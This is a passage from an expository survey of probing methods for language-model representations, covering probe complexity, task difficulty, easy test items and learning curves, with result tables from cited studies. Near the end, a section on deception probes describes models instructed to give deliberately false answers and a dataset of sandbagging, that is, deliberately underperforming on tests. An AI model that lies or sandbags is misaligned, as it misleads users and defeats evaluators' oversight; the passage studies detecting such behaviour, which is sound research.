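The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so someone has to choose where the axis ends, and that choice can decide which representation scores higher. If representation B reaches an accuracy of 0.65 with a probe of almost no complexity and never improves, its hypervolume is 0.65 wherever the axis ends. That is higher than A's 0.58, but if the axis runs to 800, A's hypervolume rises to 0.69 and A scores higher. Pimentel and colleagues ended the axis at 400 for the two labelling tasks and at 700 for parsing. They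 advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves it is computed from.

### Why neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough

The most powerful probe is the best choice if accuracy is the only goal. The argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* implies that the probe's score then approaches the information in the sentence itself, which is the same for every contextual network. Probing becomes an ordinary attempt to build the best tagger, and we learn little about the representation from the result.

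If simplicity were all that mattered, one-hot vectors would be the best representation of grammar. A very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, and a one-hot vector provides that in the most accessible form. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning found that BERT beat ELMo at every rank on a syntactic task, but they did not include one-hot vectors in the comparison.

Pimentel and colleagues trained probes in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish on four kinds of vector: multilingual BERT, fastText, one-hot vectors, and random vectors that assign each word a fixed list of random numbers. These random vectors ignore context, so they are not the output of a random encoder. For English they added ALBERT and RoBERTa, two variants of BERT. For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 100 linear probes with limits on rank or nuclear norm, and 50 probes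 with zero to five hidden layers, whose complexity they measured by shuffling.

Probes for parts of speech were often more accurate with non-contextual vectors than with contextual ones. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors together dominated BERT, meaning that at every nuclear norm at least one of them allowed a more accurate probe. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT for complex ones. Taken at face value, these results would mean that BERT's vectors contain no more syntax than a list of words does.

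The advantage of one-hot vectors at low nuclear norms may be partly an artefact of scale. If one multiplies a representation by 10 and divides W by 10, the predictions and the rank of W stay the same, but its nuclear norm falls to a tenth. Pimentel and colleagues kept most representations fixed but let the probe learn a vector for each one-hot code, and they penalised only W. The probe could therefore keep W small by making the learned vectors large.

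### Dependency parsing

For the harder task, dependency parsing, Pimentel and colleagues adapted a well-known parser that Dozat and Manning published in 2017. It passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word's role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent. A matrix W then scores every pair:

score(i, j) = MLP_head(hᵢ) · W · MLP_dep(hⱼ)

For each word j, a softmax turns the scores of all candidate heads i into probabilities. The measure of complexity is how many heads the parser could memorise after they were shuffled within each sentence.

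The parser has to compare words within one sentence, and non-contextual vectors are badly suited to this. In "The guard watches the door", the two occurrences of "the" have different heads, "guard" and "door". If we ignore the capital letter, fastText gives both the same vector, so the parser must give them the same probabilities over heads and can get at most one right.

The table shows the lookup accuracies and, for each task, the hypervolumes of BERT and fastText under the label-shuffled measure.

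| Language | Lookup: parts of speech | Lookup: arc labels | Parts of speech: BERT / fastText | Arc labels: BERT / fastText | Parsing: BERT / fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 86% | 67% | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 86% | 68% | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 87% | 63% | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 72% | 62% | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
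| Turkish | 83% | 58% | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

In English, BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 on parts of speech to 0.11 on arc labels and 0.17 on parsing. Basque and Finnish follow the same pattern. The random vectors reach 0.39 on English parsing, almost as high as fastText, so what fastText has learned about words barely helps a parser that has no word-order information.

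The evidence only partly supports the call for harder tasks. In English, the gap between the two representations on arc labelling is two thirds as large as the gap on parsing, although Pimentel and colleagues count arc labelling among the "toyish" tasks. In Turkish, parsing separates the representations barely better than arc labelling does.

In Marathi, fastText beats BERT even on parsing, by 0.27 to 0.25, most likely because data is scarce. The Marathi treebank has only a few hundred sentences while the others have thousands, which would also explain why the lookup does worst on Marathi parts of speech. Multilingual BERT was presumably also trained on less Marathi than English. A harder task can't reveal a difference between representations if the probe has too few examples to learn it or if there is no difference.

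The label-shuffled measure of probe complexity probably puts BERT at a disadvantage. fastText gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, so no probe can memorise different random tags for two occurrences, and the same MLP counts as less complex on fastText than on BERT. The hypervolumes may therefore underestimate BERT's lead on parsing.

### Does the stronger probe do the work?

A harder task usually needs a stronger probe, and a stronger probe may compute the answer itself. The parsing experiments confirm this need, since linear probes could not match MLPs there. A critic could say that Pimentel and colleagues have exchanged one problem for another, because the accuracy of a good parser on top of BERT may come from the parser rather than from BERT.

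They have two replies. First, they removed the recurrent network that Dozat and Manning's parser uses to read the sentence. The remaining parser scores two words at a time, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those words' vectors. Second, they plot complexity on its own axis, so a probe that succeeds only through high capacity does not raise the curve at the simple end, and readers can compare BERT with fastText at equal complexity.

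These replies deal well with memorisation but less well with simple rules that the probe might learn. This concern resembles the context-only hypothesis. BERT adds each word's position to its vector before the first layer, so a probe that can recover positions and word identities could learn to attach "the" to the next noun. This rule takes very little memory, so it would raise the score without making the probe look complex.

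Pimentel and colleagues conclude that contextual representations encode much more syntactic knowledge than non-contextual ones. Their results show that contextual vectors are more useful to a parser, but not how much of the benefit comes from training and how much from simply recording each word's position. The comparison with fastText can't separate the two, because fastText vectors don't record position and the experiments did not include an untrained copy of BERT.

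### No neutral measure of complexity

The ranking of two representations can also depend on how one measures probe complexity. On Finnish part-of-speech tagging, fastText beats BERT 0.90 to 0.86 under the nuclear norm, loses 0.78 to 0.80 under rank, and ties at 0.71 under shuffled labels.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that probe complexity is an open problem. A rank limit restricts what a probe can compute. The nuclear-norm penalty allows any matrix but steers training towards those with a small nuclear norm. In Bayesian terms, the penalty acts as a prior, an assumption about which probes are more plausible before seeing the data. Researchers can always choose a prior that favours the probes they like. This problem also affects codelengths built on a prior.

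The shuffling measures need no explicit prior, but researchers still have to choose which probe architectures to train. A linear probe assumes that the information lies in a flat subspace of the representation. In 2019, Reif and colleagues found that a word's position in the sentence often follows a spiral in BERT's vectors, which a flat subspace fits poorly. If the candidate probes suit one representation better than another, that representation's frontier will look better as a result.

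*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) minimizes the experimenter's role in choosing the probe. For each representation, it searches simple and complex probes for the kind with the highest evidence, which is the probability that kind of probe assigns to the observed labels, averaged over its possible weights. Different representations did best with different probe architectures, so an experiment with only one kind of probe could easily have ranked them wrongly. But averaging over possible weights again requires a prior.

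### Removing the items a probe can memorise

One can remove the easy items from an easy task instead of replacing the task. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) tried this on 17 datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. In edge probing, the probe labels a span of text, or a pair of spans, using only their vectors. For example, it might label "Barack Obama" as a person or decide whether "he" refers to Obama.

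They looked for test items that also occur in the training data with only one label. For example, if "Google" is always an organisation in both the training and test data, a probe can classify it correctly by memorising its label. By their count, such items make up 90% to 98% of the three part-of-speech test sets and 62% of the arc labels in the Penn Treebank, but only 3% of a dataset about relations between nouns.

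They trained linear probes and MLPs on the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa, and on copies of both with random weights. They then removed the memorisable items from the test sets and scored the same probes again. The table gives the accuracies of the MLP probes on BERT, as rounded percentages. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the published percentage drops.

| Task | Memorisable share | All items: trained / random BERT | Remaining items: trained / random BERT |
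|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97 | 97 / 83 | 84 / 49 |
| Names of people, places and so on (CoNLL-2003) | 87 | 97 / 85 | 87 / 57 |
| Arc labels (Penn Treebank) | 62 | 93 / 65 | 87 / 44 |
| Are two words linked? (Penn Treebank) | 68 | 90 / 82 | 87 / 80 |

Removing the memorisable items increases the trained network's lead on parts of speech from 14 points to 35, as one would expect if those items had been hiding part of it. Accuracy fell more with random encoders than with trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, and four of the other six had relatively few items to remove. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that easy test items largely explain why earlier studies found trained and random encoders so similar.

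The results support a weaker conclusion. There was already a clear 14-point lead before they removed anything, so their experiment does not reproduce the near-ties of earlier work, such as the one Hewitt and Liang found with ELMo. An untrained BERT seems to be a worse baseline than the untrained recurrent network that Hewitt and Liang used, and the choice of random encoder may matter as much as the choice of items.

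It is also unclear which items they removed. They count 89.7% of parts of speech in the English Web Treebank as memorisable, but the lookup of Pimentel and colleagues reached only 86% on the same treebank. The lookup would get every item that fits their description right, so it should have reached at least 89.7%. Different versions or tag sets could explain the discrepancy.

The filter may instead have removed every test item whose word and label occur together anywhere in the training data. The remaining items would then include words that had only other labels in training, which a probe that relies on memory is bound to get wrong. The filtered test would therefore exaggerate the weakness of random encoders.

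The last row of the table fits worst with the idea that harder tasks separate representations better. Deciding whether two words are linked is the edge-probing task closest to parsing, yet the untrained network scores within 8 points of the trained one, and removing the memorisable items does not widen the gap. The dataset has twice as many examples as arcs, so it seems to contain equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. An untrained BERT does much better than that, which fits the suspicion that positions and word identities alone help a lot in finding links.

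A task that is too hard for a probe can also obscure differences between representations, because the scores all fall near chance instead of near the maximum. In a set of difficult pronouns, the probe has to decide whether a pronoun refers to a given phrase. On the filtered items, a linear probe got 48.4% right with trained BERT and 49.7% with random BERT. An MLP got 59.9% right with trained BERT and 49.7% with random BERT, a difference that the linear probe's scores didn't show.

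### Easy items in tests of current models

The ceiling effect persists in larger models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. In English, linear probes stayed close to 90–100% accuracy at every layer, which leaves little room for accuracy to differ between layers.

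The same probes recovered a word's dictionary form (its lexeme) less and less accurately in deeper layers. Li and Subramani favour the interpretation that models preserve grammar and discard word identity, but concede that task difficulty may explain part of the contrast, since a probe has to choose among far more dictionary forms than inflections. A small loss of information could lower accuracy by many points on the harder task and by almost none on the easier one.

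For properties of whole texts, the usual counterpart of the dictionary lookup is a classifier that is given only the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probes for the kind of thinking a question demands. Its probes score roughly 90%, well above baselines that use word statistics and sentence embeddings. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for the steps of a model's written reasoning beat text-only classifiers overall. The main exception is the step in which a model breaks a problem into parts, where the text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe because models introduce this step with stereotyped phrases.

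Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compare ordinary items with items that defeat the shortcut. Before the model answers a user's request, their probes predict whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three parts are right. The baseline classifier uses which words and word pairs occur in the request.

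On 920 ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and the baseline 83.3%, a gap of about 11 points. Another 220 requests had misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On these requests, the probe scored 60.5% and the baseline 38.6%, doubling the gap to about 22 points. Results were similar for the other three models.

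But the wider gap does not mean that the probe coped better with misleading wording. It made 64% fewer errors than the baseline on the ordinary requests but only 36% fewer on the misleading ones, so its advantage shrank by this measure, which allows for the ceiling. Its own accuracy also fell by more than 33 points. The probe seems to have relied partly on the same cues as the baseline. Misleading items make it easier to see what a probe gets from the representation beyond those cues, and here they also showed that the ordinary test had overstated the probe's performance.

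An average over a whole corpus can hide easy items even when the task is parsing. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied "structural probes" on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Such a probe learns a linear transformation after which the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of links between them in the syntax tree. They then reconstructed the tree by joining the closest words. Their baseline was the distances between the original, untransformed vectors.

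Overall, the trained probes found far more of the correct links than the baseline. But their accuracy fell steeply as the number of words between subject and verb grew. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", just three words in between lowered it by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In "The cat that the fox chases moves", by contrast, the inner subject and verb ("fox" and "chases") are next to each other. The baseline did as well as the trained probes on such pairs, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the words being adjacent. The baseline also matched the trained probes on very deeply nested links in ordinary text, where the trained probes did badly. A single average over all links would not show either tie.

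### Task, probe and informativeness

*Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) describes the underlying problem as a three-way trade-off between task complexity, probe complexity and how informative the result is. Even a simple probe does well on an easy task with almost any representation, but it may fail on a hard task even when the representation contains the information. If a complex probe succeeds on the hard task, its success may be due to the probe rather than the representation.

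They argue that using measures such as the Pareto hypervolume means accepting this trade-off without trying to solve it. This is fair, but plotting accuracy against complexity at least shows the trade-off, which a single accuracy figure hides.

Levy and colleagues propose to avoid the trade-off with indicator tasks, which measure a property in the representation without training a classifier. They tested the idea on gender bias in BERT's vectors for words such as "politician" and "lipstick". After they applied a method that removes linear traces of gender, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, which suggests the bias was gone.

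Their indicator measured the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours. This correlation fell only slightly, from 0.638 to 0.601. Words with the same stereotype still clustered together, in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

An indicator task has no training labels to memorise, but it finds a property only if the property shows up in the chosen similarity measure. The untrained baseline of Diego-Simón and colleagues is in effect an indicator task for syntax, since it derives the tree directly from the distances between vectors. On most sentences it missed many links that a trained linear transformation could find.

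## What makes a probing task hard, and which kinds of difficulty are informative?

A harder probing task helps to compare two representations only if a better representation can overcome the difficulty. English dependency parsing is such a task for BERT and fastText. The difficult pronouns in the previous section were not, at least for a linear probe, which scored near chance on trained and untrained BERT alike. A task can be hard for at least five reasons:

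- The labels may be noisy or ambiguous. In "I saw her duck", annotators could reasonably tag "duck" as a noun or as a verb.
- There may be many classes, or classes of very uneven size. A probe that identifies spoken words may have to choose among dozens of them, some with few examples.
- The label may depend on context beyond the word, as the tag of "watches" does.
- The mapping from the representation to the label may be complicated, for instance if the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign.
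- The test set may differ from the training set. A probe trained on plain answers may have to classify answers written in the style of a pirate.

Tasks that require context or a complicated mapping to the labels can reveal differences between representations, because representations differ in what information about the sentence they contain and how directly a probe can use it. Noisy labels generally just lower every score. The number of classes and a changed test set can either reveal differences or lower every score, and it often takes a further experiment to find out which.

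### Noise and floor effects

Suppose someone flips a share e of the labels in a two-class test set at random. A probe whose true accuracy is a then scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the test labels in a binary task is flipped at random, the accuracy gap between any two probes is multiplied by 1 − 2e. For probes with true accuracies of 90% and 70%, flipping 10% of the labels lowers the scores to 82% and 66%, and flipping 30% lowers them to 66% and 58%. When half the labels are flipped, both probes score 50%. Errors in the training labels usually lower the scores further.

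Items that a probe can't solve with either representation also narrow the gap between the two. In the previous section's example, the representations differed by 40 points on the items that a probe couldn't solve from the word alone. If a probe can solve a share s of the items from the word alone and fails on another share h with both representations, the gap is 0.4 × (1 − s − h). With s at 20% and h at 70%, the gap is 4 points. Making a task harder widens the gap if it replaces items that a probe can solve from the word alone with items that only the better representation helps to solve. The gap doesn't change if the new items are unsolvable with either representation.

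When a task is so hard that scores stay near chance, the result is a floor effect, the counterpart of the ceiling effect on easy tasks. The probe may cause the floor rather than the representation, as with a linear probe on the two-sign problem. Two scores near chance are therefore no evidence that two representations are equally good.

### Measuring difficulty in bits

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a dataset's difficulty as a lack of usable information. The smaller I_V(X → Y) is, the harder the dataset is for the family of predictors V. They also define a version for a single item with input x and label y, called pointwise V-information or PVI:

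PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g(y) + log₂ g′(y | x)

Here g is a model trained without the input, so it learns only how common each label is, and g′ is the same kind of model trained with the input. The average PVI over held-out items estimates the usable information. If there are two equally common labels and g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. If g′ gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.05, the PVI is 1 − 4.32 = −3.32 bits, which means that g predicted that label better than g′ did.

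Usable information can be compared between datasets with different labels because it is zero whenever the inputs have nothing to do with the labels. Accuracy can't be compared this way because it depends partly on how common the largest class is. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights on two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MultiNLI) and one about whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). SNLI was the easiest for BERT because it contained the most usable information. In all three datasets, BERT started to make mistakes when the usable information in a single example (its PVI) fell to about 0.5 bits.

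The same calculation works for a family of probes on frozen representations, but we can't tell from a low value alone why a task is hard. If the labels are random, the usable information is zero for every family. In the two-sign problem, it is zero for linear probes and close to 1 bit for MLPs. Trying a stronger probe can therefore help distinguish a complicated mapping from noise.

Changing the input can show whether a task needs context. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word order had a limited effect on the difficulty of SNLI. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use. A probing task based on that dataset would reveal little about how a representation encodes context, even if probes scored poorly on it.

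Some of the items with the lowest PVI were mislabelled. CoLA labels "Cynthia chewed." as ungrammatical, although many English speakers would accept it, and its PVI is about −3.5 bits. A harder test built by keeping the items that models get wrong will probably include labelling errors too.

### Human ratings and model-derived ratings

Recent work on problem difficulty shows how easy it is to mistake a property of the labels for a property of the representation. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) uses linear probes to predict the difficulty of maths and programming problems from the activations of 60 language models. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

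The best probe scored 0.88 on problems from the AMC, a maths competition for secondary-school students, using difficulty ratings based on the students' results. On Codeforces programming problems, whose ratings also come from human data, the best score was 0.81. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems with ratings based on language models' results, the best score was only 0.58.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how difficult humans find a problem but struggle to predict how difficult other models will find it. They also mention that ratings based on models' results may be noisy. The comparison can't show whether noise explains the difference, because AMC and GSM8K contain different problems and may cover different ranges of difficulty.

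If a probe's errors have the same typical size on both datasets and are unrelated to true difficulty, Pearson correlations of 0.88 on one and 0.58 on the other would mean that difficulty varies about 2.6 times as widely in the first. Competition problems plausibly vary more in difficulty than school word problems, but this is probably too uncertain for us to attribute the whole gap to it.

Lugoloobi and Russell's stronger evidence comes from following Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through reinforcement learning on maths problems. Probes for the human ratings stayed stable or improved during training, while scores for probes of the model-derived ratings fell by up to half in early and middle layers. The labels did not change during training, so neither their noise nor their range can explain the fall by itself. However, they tracked this in only one training run.

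In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the same AMC problems to predict either the human rating or the model's own success rate. The probes made these predictions before the model began its answer. The researchers also trained a baseline on weighted word counts from the problem text. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, can reason at low, medium or high effort. The table gives rank correlations.

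| Model | Human rating: linear probe | Human rating: word counts | Success rate: linear probe | Success rate: word counts | Success rate: MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

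The gap between the two kinds of label persists, so it isn't just due to different problems. Sampling noise is probably not the main cause for Qwen either, because each of its success rates is based on 50 attempts and has a standard error of at most 0.07.

But human ratings are also much easier to predict from the words alone, perhaps because the topic and vocabulary of a competition problem reveal its level. For Qwen, the linear probe's correlation is higher than that of word counts by 0.15 on human ratings and 0.17 on success rates. The activations therefore seem to add about as much beyond the wording for both labels, although equal gains in correlation don't necessarily mean equal gains in information.

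Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the 31% fall in the linear probe's correlation, from 0.58 to 0.40, as a sign that more reasoning makes information about success less accessible in the activations. The word-count baseline casts doubt on this interpretation, because its correlation falls by 40% on the same problems even though it doesn't use the activations. The success rates themselves must therefore have become harder to predict.

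A likely reason is that GPT-OSS solves more problems when it reasons for longer. Each success rate comes from only five attempts, so it can take only six values, and many problems may be tied at the top. The labels would then vary little, leaving few differences for the probe to predict.

The last column may show a floor effect. At high effort, the MLP's correlation is 0.11, lower than the 0.19 for problem length. Someone who tried only the MLP might conclude that the activations contain almost no information about success, but a linear probe on the same model reaches 0.40. The MLP had only 640 training problems and probably overfit.

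### Changing the number of word classes

The choice of classes can also change which layer appears best. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, studied XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers. They trained linear probes to identify words in short audio clips and used the probes' loss to estimate the mutual information between the word and each layer's representation. With 76 words as the classes, the estimates were highest in the middle layers.

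The rise in the linear probes' estimates towards the middle of the network must mean that the words became easier to separate linearly, because by the data processing inequality a layer cannot contain more information about the words than the layers before it. The fall afterwards may also reflect a change in how easily a linear probe can separate the words, rather than a loss of information. Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the layers above each representation, which amounts to using a much more powerful, nonlinear probe. This gave higher estimates than the linear probes did, which suggests that later layers still contain information about words in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

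They then varied the minimum number of examples a word needed to be included. A low minimum admits more words, many of them rare. As they raised it, the task became easier and the peak in the middle layers faded. The fine-tuned estimates, as a share of label entropy, stayed roughly the same. So the layer profile changed when they left out some words, even though the network and the kind of probe were the same.

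In this experiment, a higher minimum simultaneously reduces the number of classes, makes their sizes more even, and raises the number of examples in the smallest class. The number of classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues also probed for 99 phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and found no peak in the middle. They required at least 1,000 examples for each phoneme but only 200 for each word, so a shortage of examples may matter more than the number of classes. An experiment could test this by keeping the words the same and varying only the number of examples of each.

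A statement such as "word information peaks at layer 12" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the classes and the amount of training data. The same caution applies to the apparent order of grammatical steps in BERT, because tasks such as part-of-speech and arc labelling also differ in the number and size of their classes. The order would be more convincing if it stayed the same after experimenters merged classes or equalised their sizes.

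### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

An experimenter can make the test items harder than the training items. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, argue that a probe that relies on shallow regularities should then fail, while success would be evidence that it uses abstract linguistic knowledge in the representation. They trained a small MLP on BERT's vectors to predict parts of speech and arc labels, and ranked the items by difficulty with six scoring functions.

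| Scoring function | An item is harder if | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | its sentence has more words | Both |
| Arc length | the two linked words are further apart | Arc labels |
| Tag proportion | the word has this tag less often in the training data | Parts of speech |
| Most frequent tag | the tag is not the word's most frequent one | Parts of speech |
| Loss | ten trained probes have a higher average loss on it | Both |
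| Speed of learning | ten probes get it right at fewer checkpoints early in training | Both |

For most of these functions, they trained on items below the median score and tested on items above the 75th percentile. As a control, they trained another probe on all the training items and tested it on the same hard test items. If both probes do badly, the test items are hard in themselves. If only the probe trained on easy items does badly, it has failed to extrapolate.

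Sentence length made little difference. For parts of speech, the probe trained on easy items was never more than 3 points below the control, presumably because long sentences contain many easy words.

The most-frequent-tag split is more informative. Its hard set contains only cases where a word's usual tag is incorrect, so a probe that had only memorised usual tags would get every familiar word wrong. The probe has to use context to get them right. Accuracy was very low in BERT's first layers and considerably higher in later ones, so the split distinguishes representations that score similarly on ordinary part-of-speech tagging. Even so, the probe trained on easy items scored 23 to 42 points below an ordinary probe on ordinary test items, and the control scored 11 to 35 points below.

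The results for arc length were worse. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained the probe only on links between adjacent words and tested it on links that spanned five or more positions, it reached at most 46% in any layer, while the control reached up to 85%. When they added links between words two positions apart to the training set, the probe reached at most 62%. They conclude that this split provides no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge from BERT.

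That conclusion depends on the probe having seen enough examples of each label in training. Some kinds of link rarely connect adjacent words. In "cats and dogs", the link between the two nouns spans two positions, so a probe trained only on adjacent words would see few examples of coordination. Some of the improvement from 46% to 62% may therefore come from labels that were previously missing or rare in the training set. A better split would include enough training examples of every label and vary only the distance.

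The two learning-based scoring functions are harder to interpret. The loss-based split is close to circular, because it tests a probe on items that similar probes got wrong, and some of those may be labelling errors. In the split by learning speed, the control did about as well as an ordinary probe, so the "hard" items weren't especially hard. The probe trained on quickly learned items failed badly, perhaps because its training set lacked whole patterns. Kunz and Kuhlmann prefer arc length and the most frequent tag, because an experimenter can see why the items they mark as hard are hard. They also acknowledge that a failure to extrapolate does not show that the information is missing from the representation.

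### A change of style or setting

Deception probes that are almost perfect on one test set can fail when the test set is changed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studies probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used system prompts to instruct the models to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. He scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The probes scored at least 0.998 on the original test set, compared with 0.5 for chance.

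Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate or sarcastic. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485 for the largest. Probes trained on plain answers and four of the styles scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow, not because larger models entangle deception with style.

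Kumar also changed the layer, which may also explain the recovery in the largest model. On the four styles left out of training, the original probe averaged 0.485. A probe trained only on plain answers reached 0.921 at the new layer, and training on varied styles raised this to 0.983. About 88% of the improvement therefore required no styled examples in the probe's training set. However, Kumar chose the new layer during the experiment with varied styles, so those examples may still have helped to find it.

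The labels make it unclear what the probes detect. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected only false answers would rank these correct answers no higher than honest ones, so even a perfect one would have an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86. Instead, the probes scored at least 0.998 on both the false answers and the correct ones. They may have been detecting an intention to deceive, or just a prompt that asked for deception. Kumar acknowledges that the identical scores favour the second, simpler explanation. If noisy labels don't lower a probe's score as expected, the probe may have learned something other than the intended property.

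Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether a probe fails on new data because the information is missing. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

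They then trained a probe directly on each of the three datasets, using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. These probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 on held-out examples. A linear probe could therefore use the information in these directions, but the first probe had learned to combine it in a way that did not transfer to the new datasets. Yoo and Skapars raised the score on the sandbagging dataset from 0.606 to 0.832 by using labelled examples from that dataset to choose a small subset of the 100 directions, while still fitting the probe's weights to the role-playing data.

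Interpreting a low score on a changed test set requires a second probe, trained on the new kind of data. If that probe also fails, the representation may lack the information or hold it in a form the probe can't use. If it succeeds, the original probe failed because of what it had learned from its own training data. A changed test set can still help compare representations. If probes trained on the same data transfer with one representation but not with another, the first may encode the property more consistently across settings.

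## What does a learning curve over training-set size show?

A learning curve shows how a probe's held-out loss or accuracy changes as it gets more training examples, and therefore how easily the probe can learn a property from a representation. For example, a probe may reach 97% accuracy on two representations but need a thousand examples with the first and a hundred thousand with the second. The property is then equally predictable from both but easier to extract from the first, a difference that a single score can't show.

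### Drawing the curve and reading it

1. Set aside a test set and use it for every point on the curve.
2. Shuffle the remaining examples and take subsets of increasing size, such as the first 100, 200, 400 and 800. The subsets are nested, so each one contains the one before it.
3. Train a new probe on each subset and record its loss or accuracy on the test set.
4. Repeat this with other shuffles and other starting weights, then plot the average and the spread.

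If the training subsets are nested, a change between two points on the learning curve comes from adding examples, not from exchanging hard examples for easy ones. Repeated draws matter most for small subsets. A sample of 100 words may contain no examples of a rare tag, so the result depends heavily on which words are in the sample.

The count of labelled examples should also include those used to choose the probe's settings or to decide when to stop training. For example, a probe trained on 100 examples and tuned on 5,000 others has used 5,100 labels.

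The left end of the curve shows how well the probe performs with few examples, and the steepness shows how much more data helps. The plateau, where more data no longer helps, approximates the best result that this kind of probe can reach. If the curve plots loss, the plateau also gives an estimate of usable information, but that estimate doesn't show how well the probe performs with few examples or how quickly it improves with more.

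*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports such curves for linear probes that predict whether a request to a language model needs an outside tool. With 90 labelled examples, the probes' AUROC was above 0.81 on all six models tested. For Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from 0.826 with 90 examples to 0.908 with 225, 0.916 with 450 and 0.936 with 900. The paper concludes that the signal is easy to extract and that the gains diminish once the probe has half the data.

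The high scores at the left end support the first conclusion, but it is less clear that the curves have plateaued. For Llama-3.3-70B, doubling the data from 225 to 450 examples added 0.008, and doubling it again added 0.020. In four of the six models, the last doubling added more than the one before. These differences may be noise, but the probes might well have kept improving with more data. Nearly any curve looks flat towards the right on a linear horizontal axis, because each doubling takes up twice the width of the last, and a logarithmic axis avoids this.

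High accuracy with few training examples also doesn't show where the information comes from. If requests that need a tool tend to contain words such as "today" or "latest", a probe could learn this pattern from a few dozen examples, using any representation that records those words. To judge a learning curve, one needs a baseline's curve for comparison.

### Trained and untrained encoders with less data

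Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained recurrent networks with untrained ones by training MLP probes on all of the roughly 40,000 labelled sentences in the Penn Treebank's training set, on 10% of them and on 1%. One task was part-of-speech labelling. The other used 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it, for example whether a verb takes an object.

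The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first layer of their largest bidirectional language model and for an untrained network. The lookup gives each word the tag it had most often in the same training sentences.

| Labelled sentences | Parts of speech: trained | Untrained | Lookup | Supertags: trained | Untrained | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.7 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
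| 10% | 96.0 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

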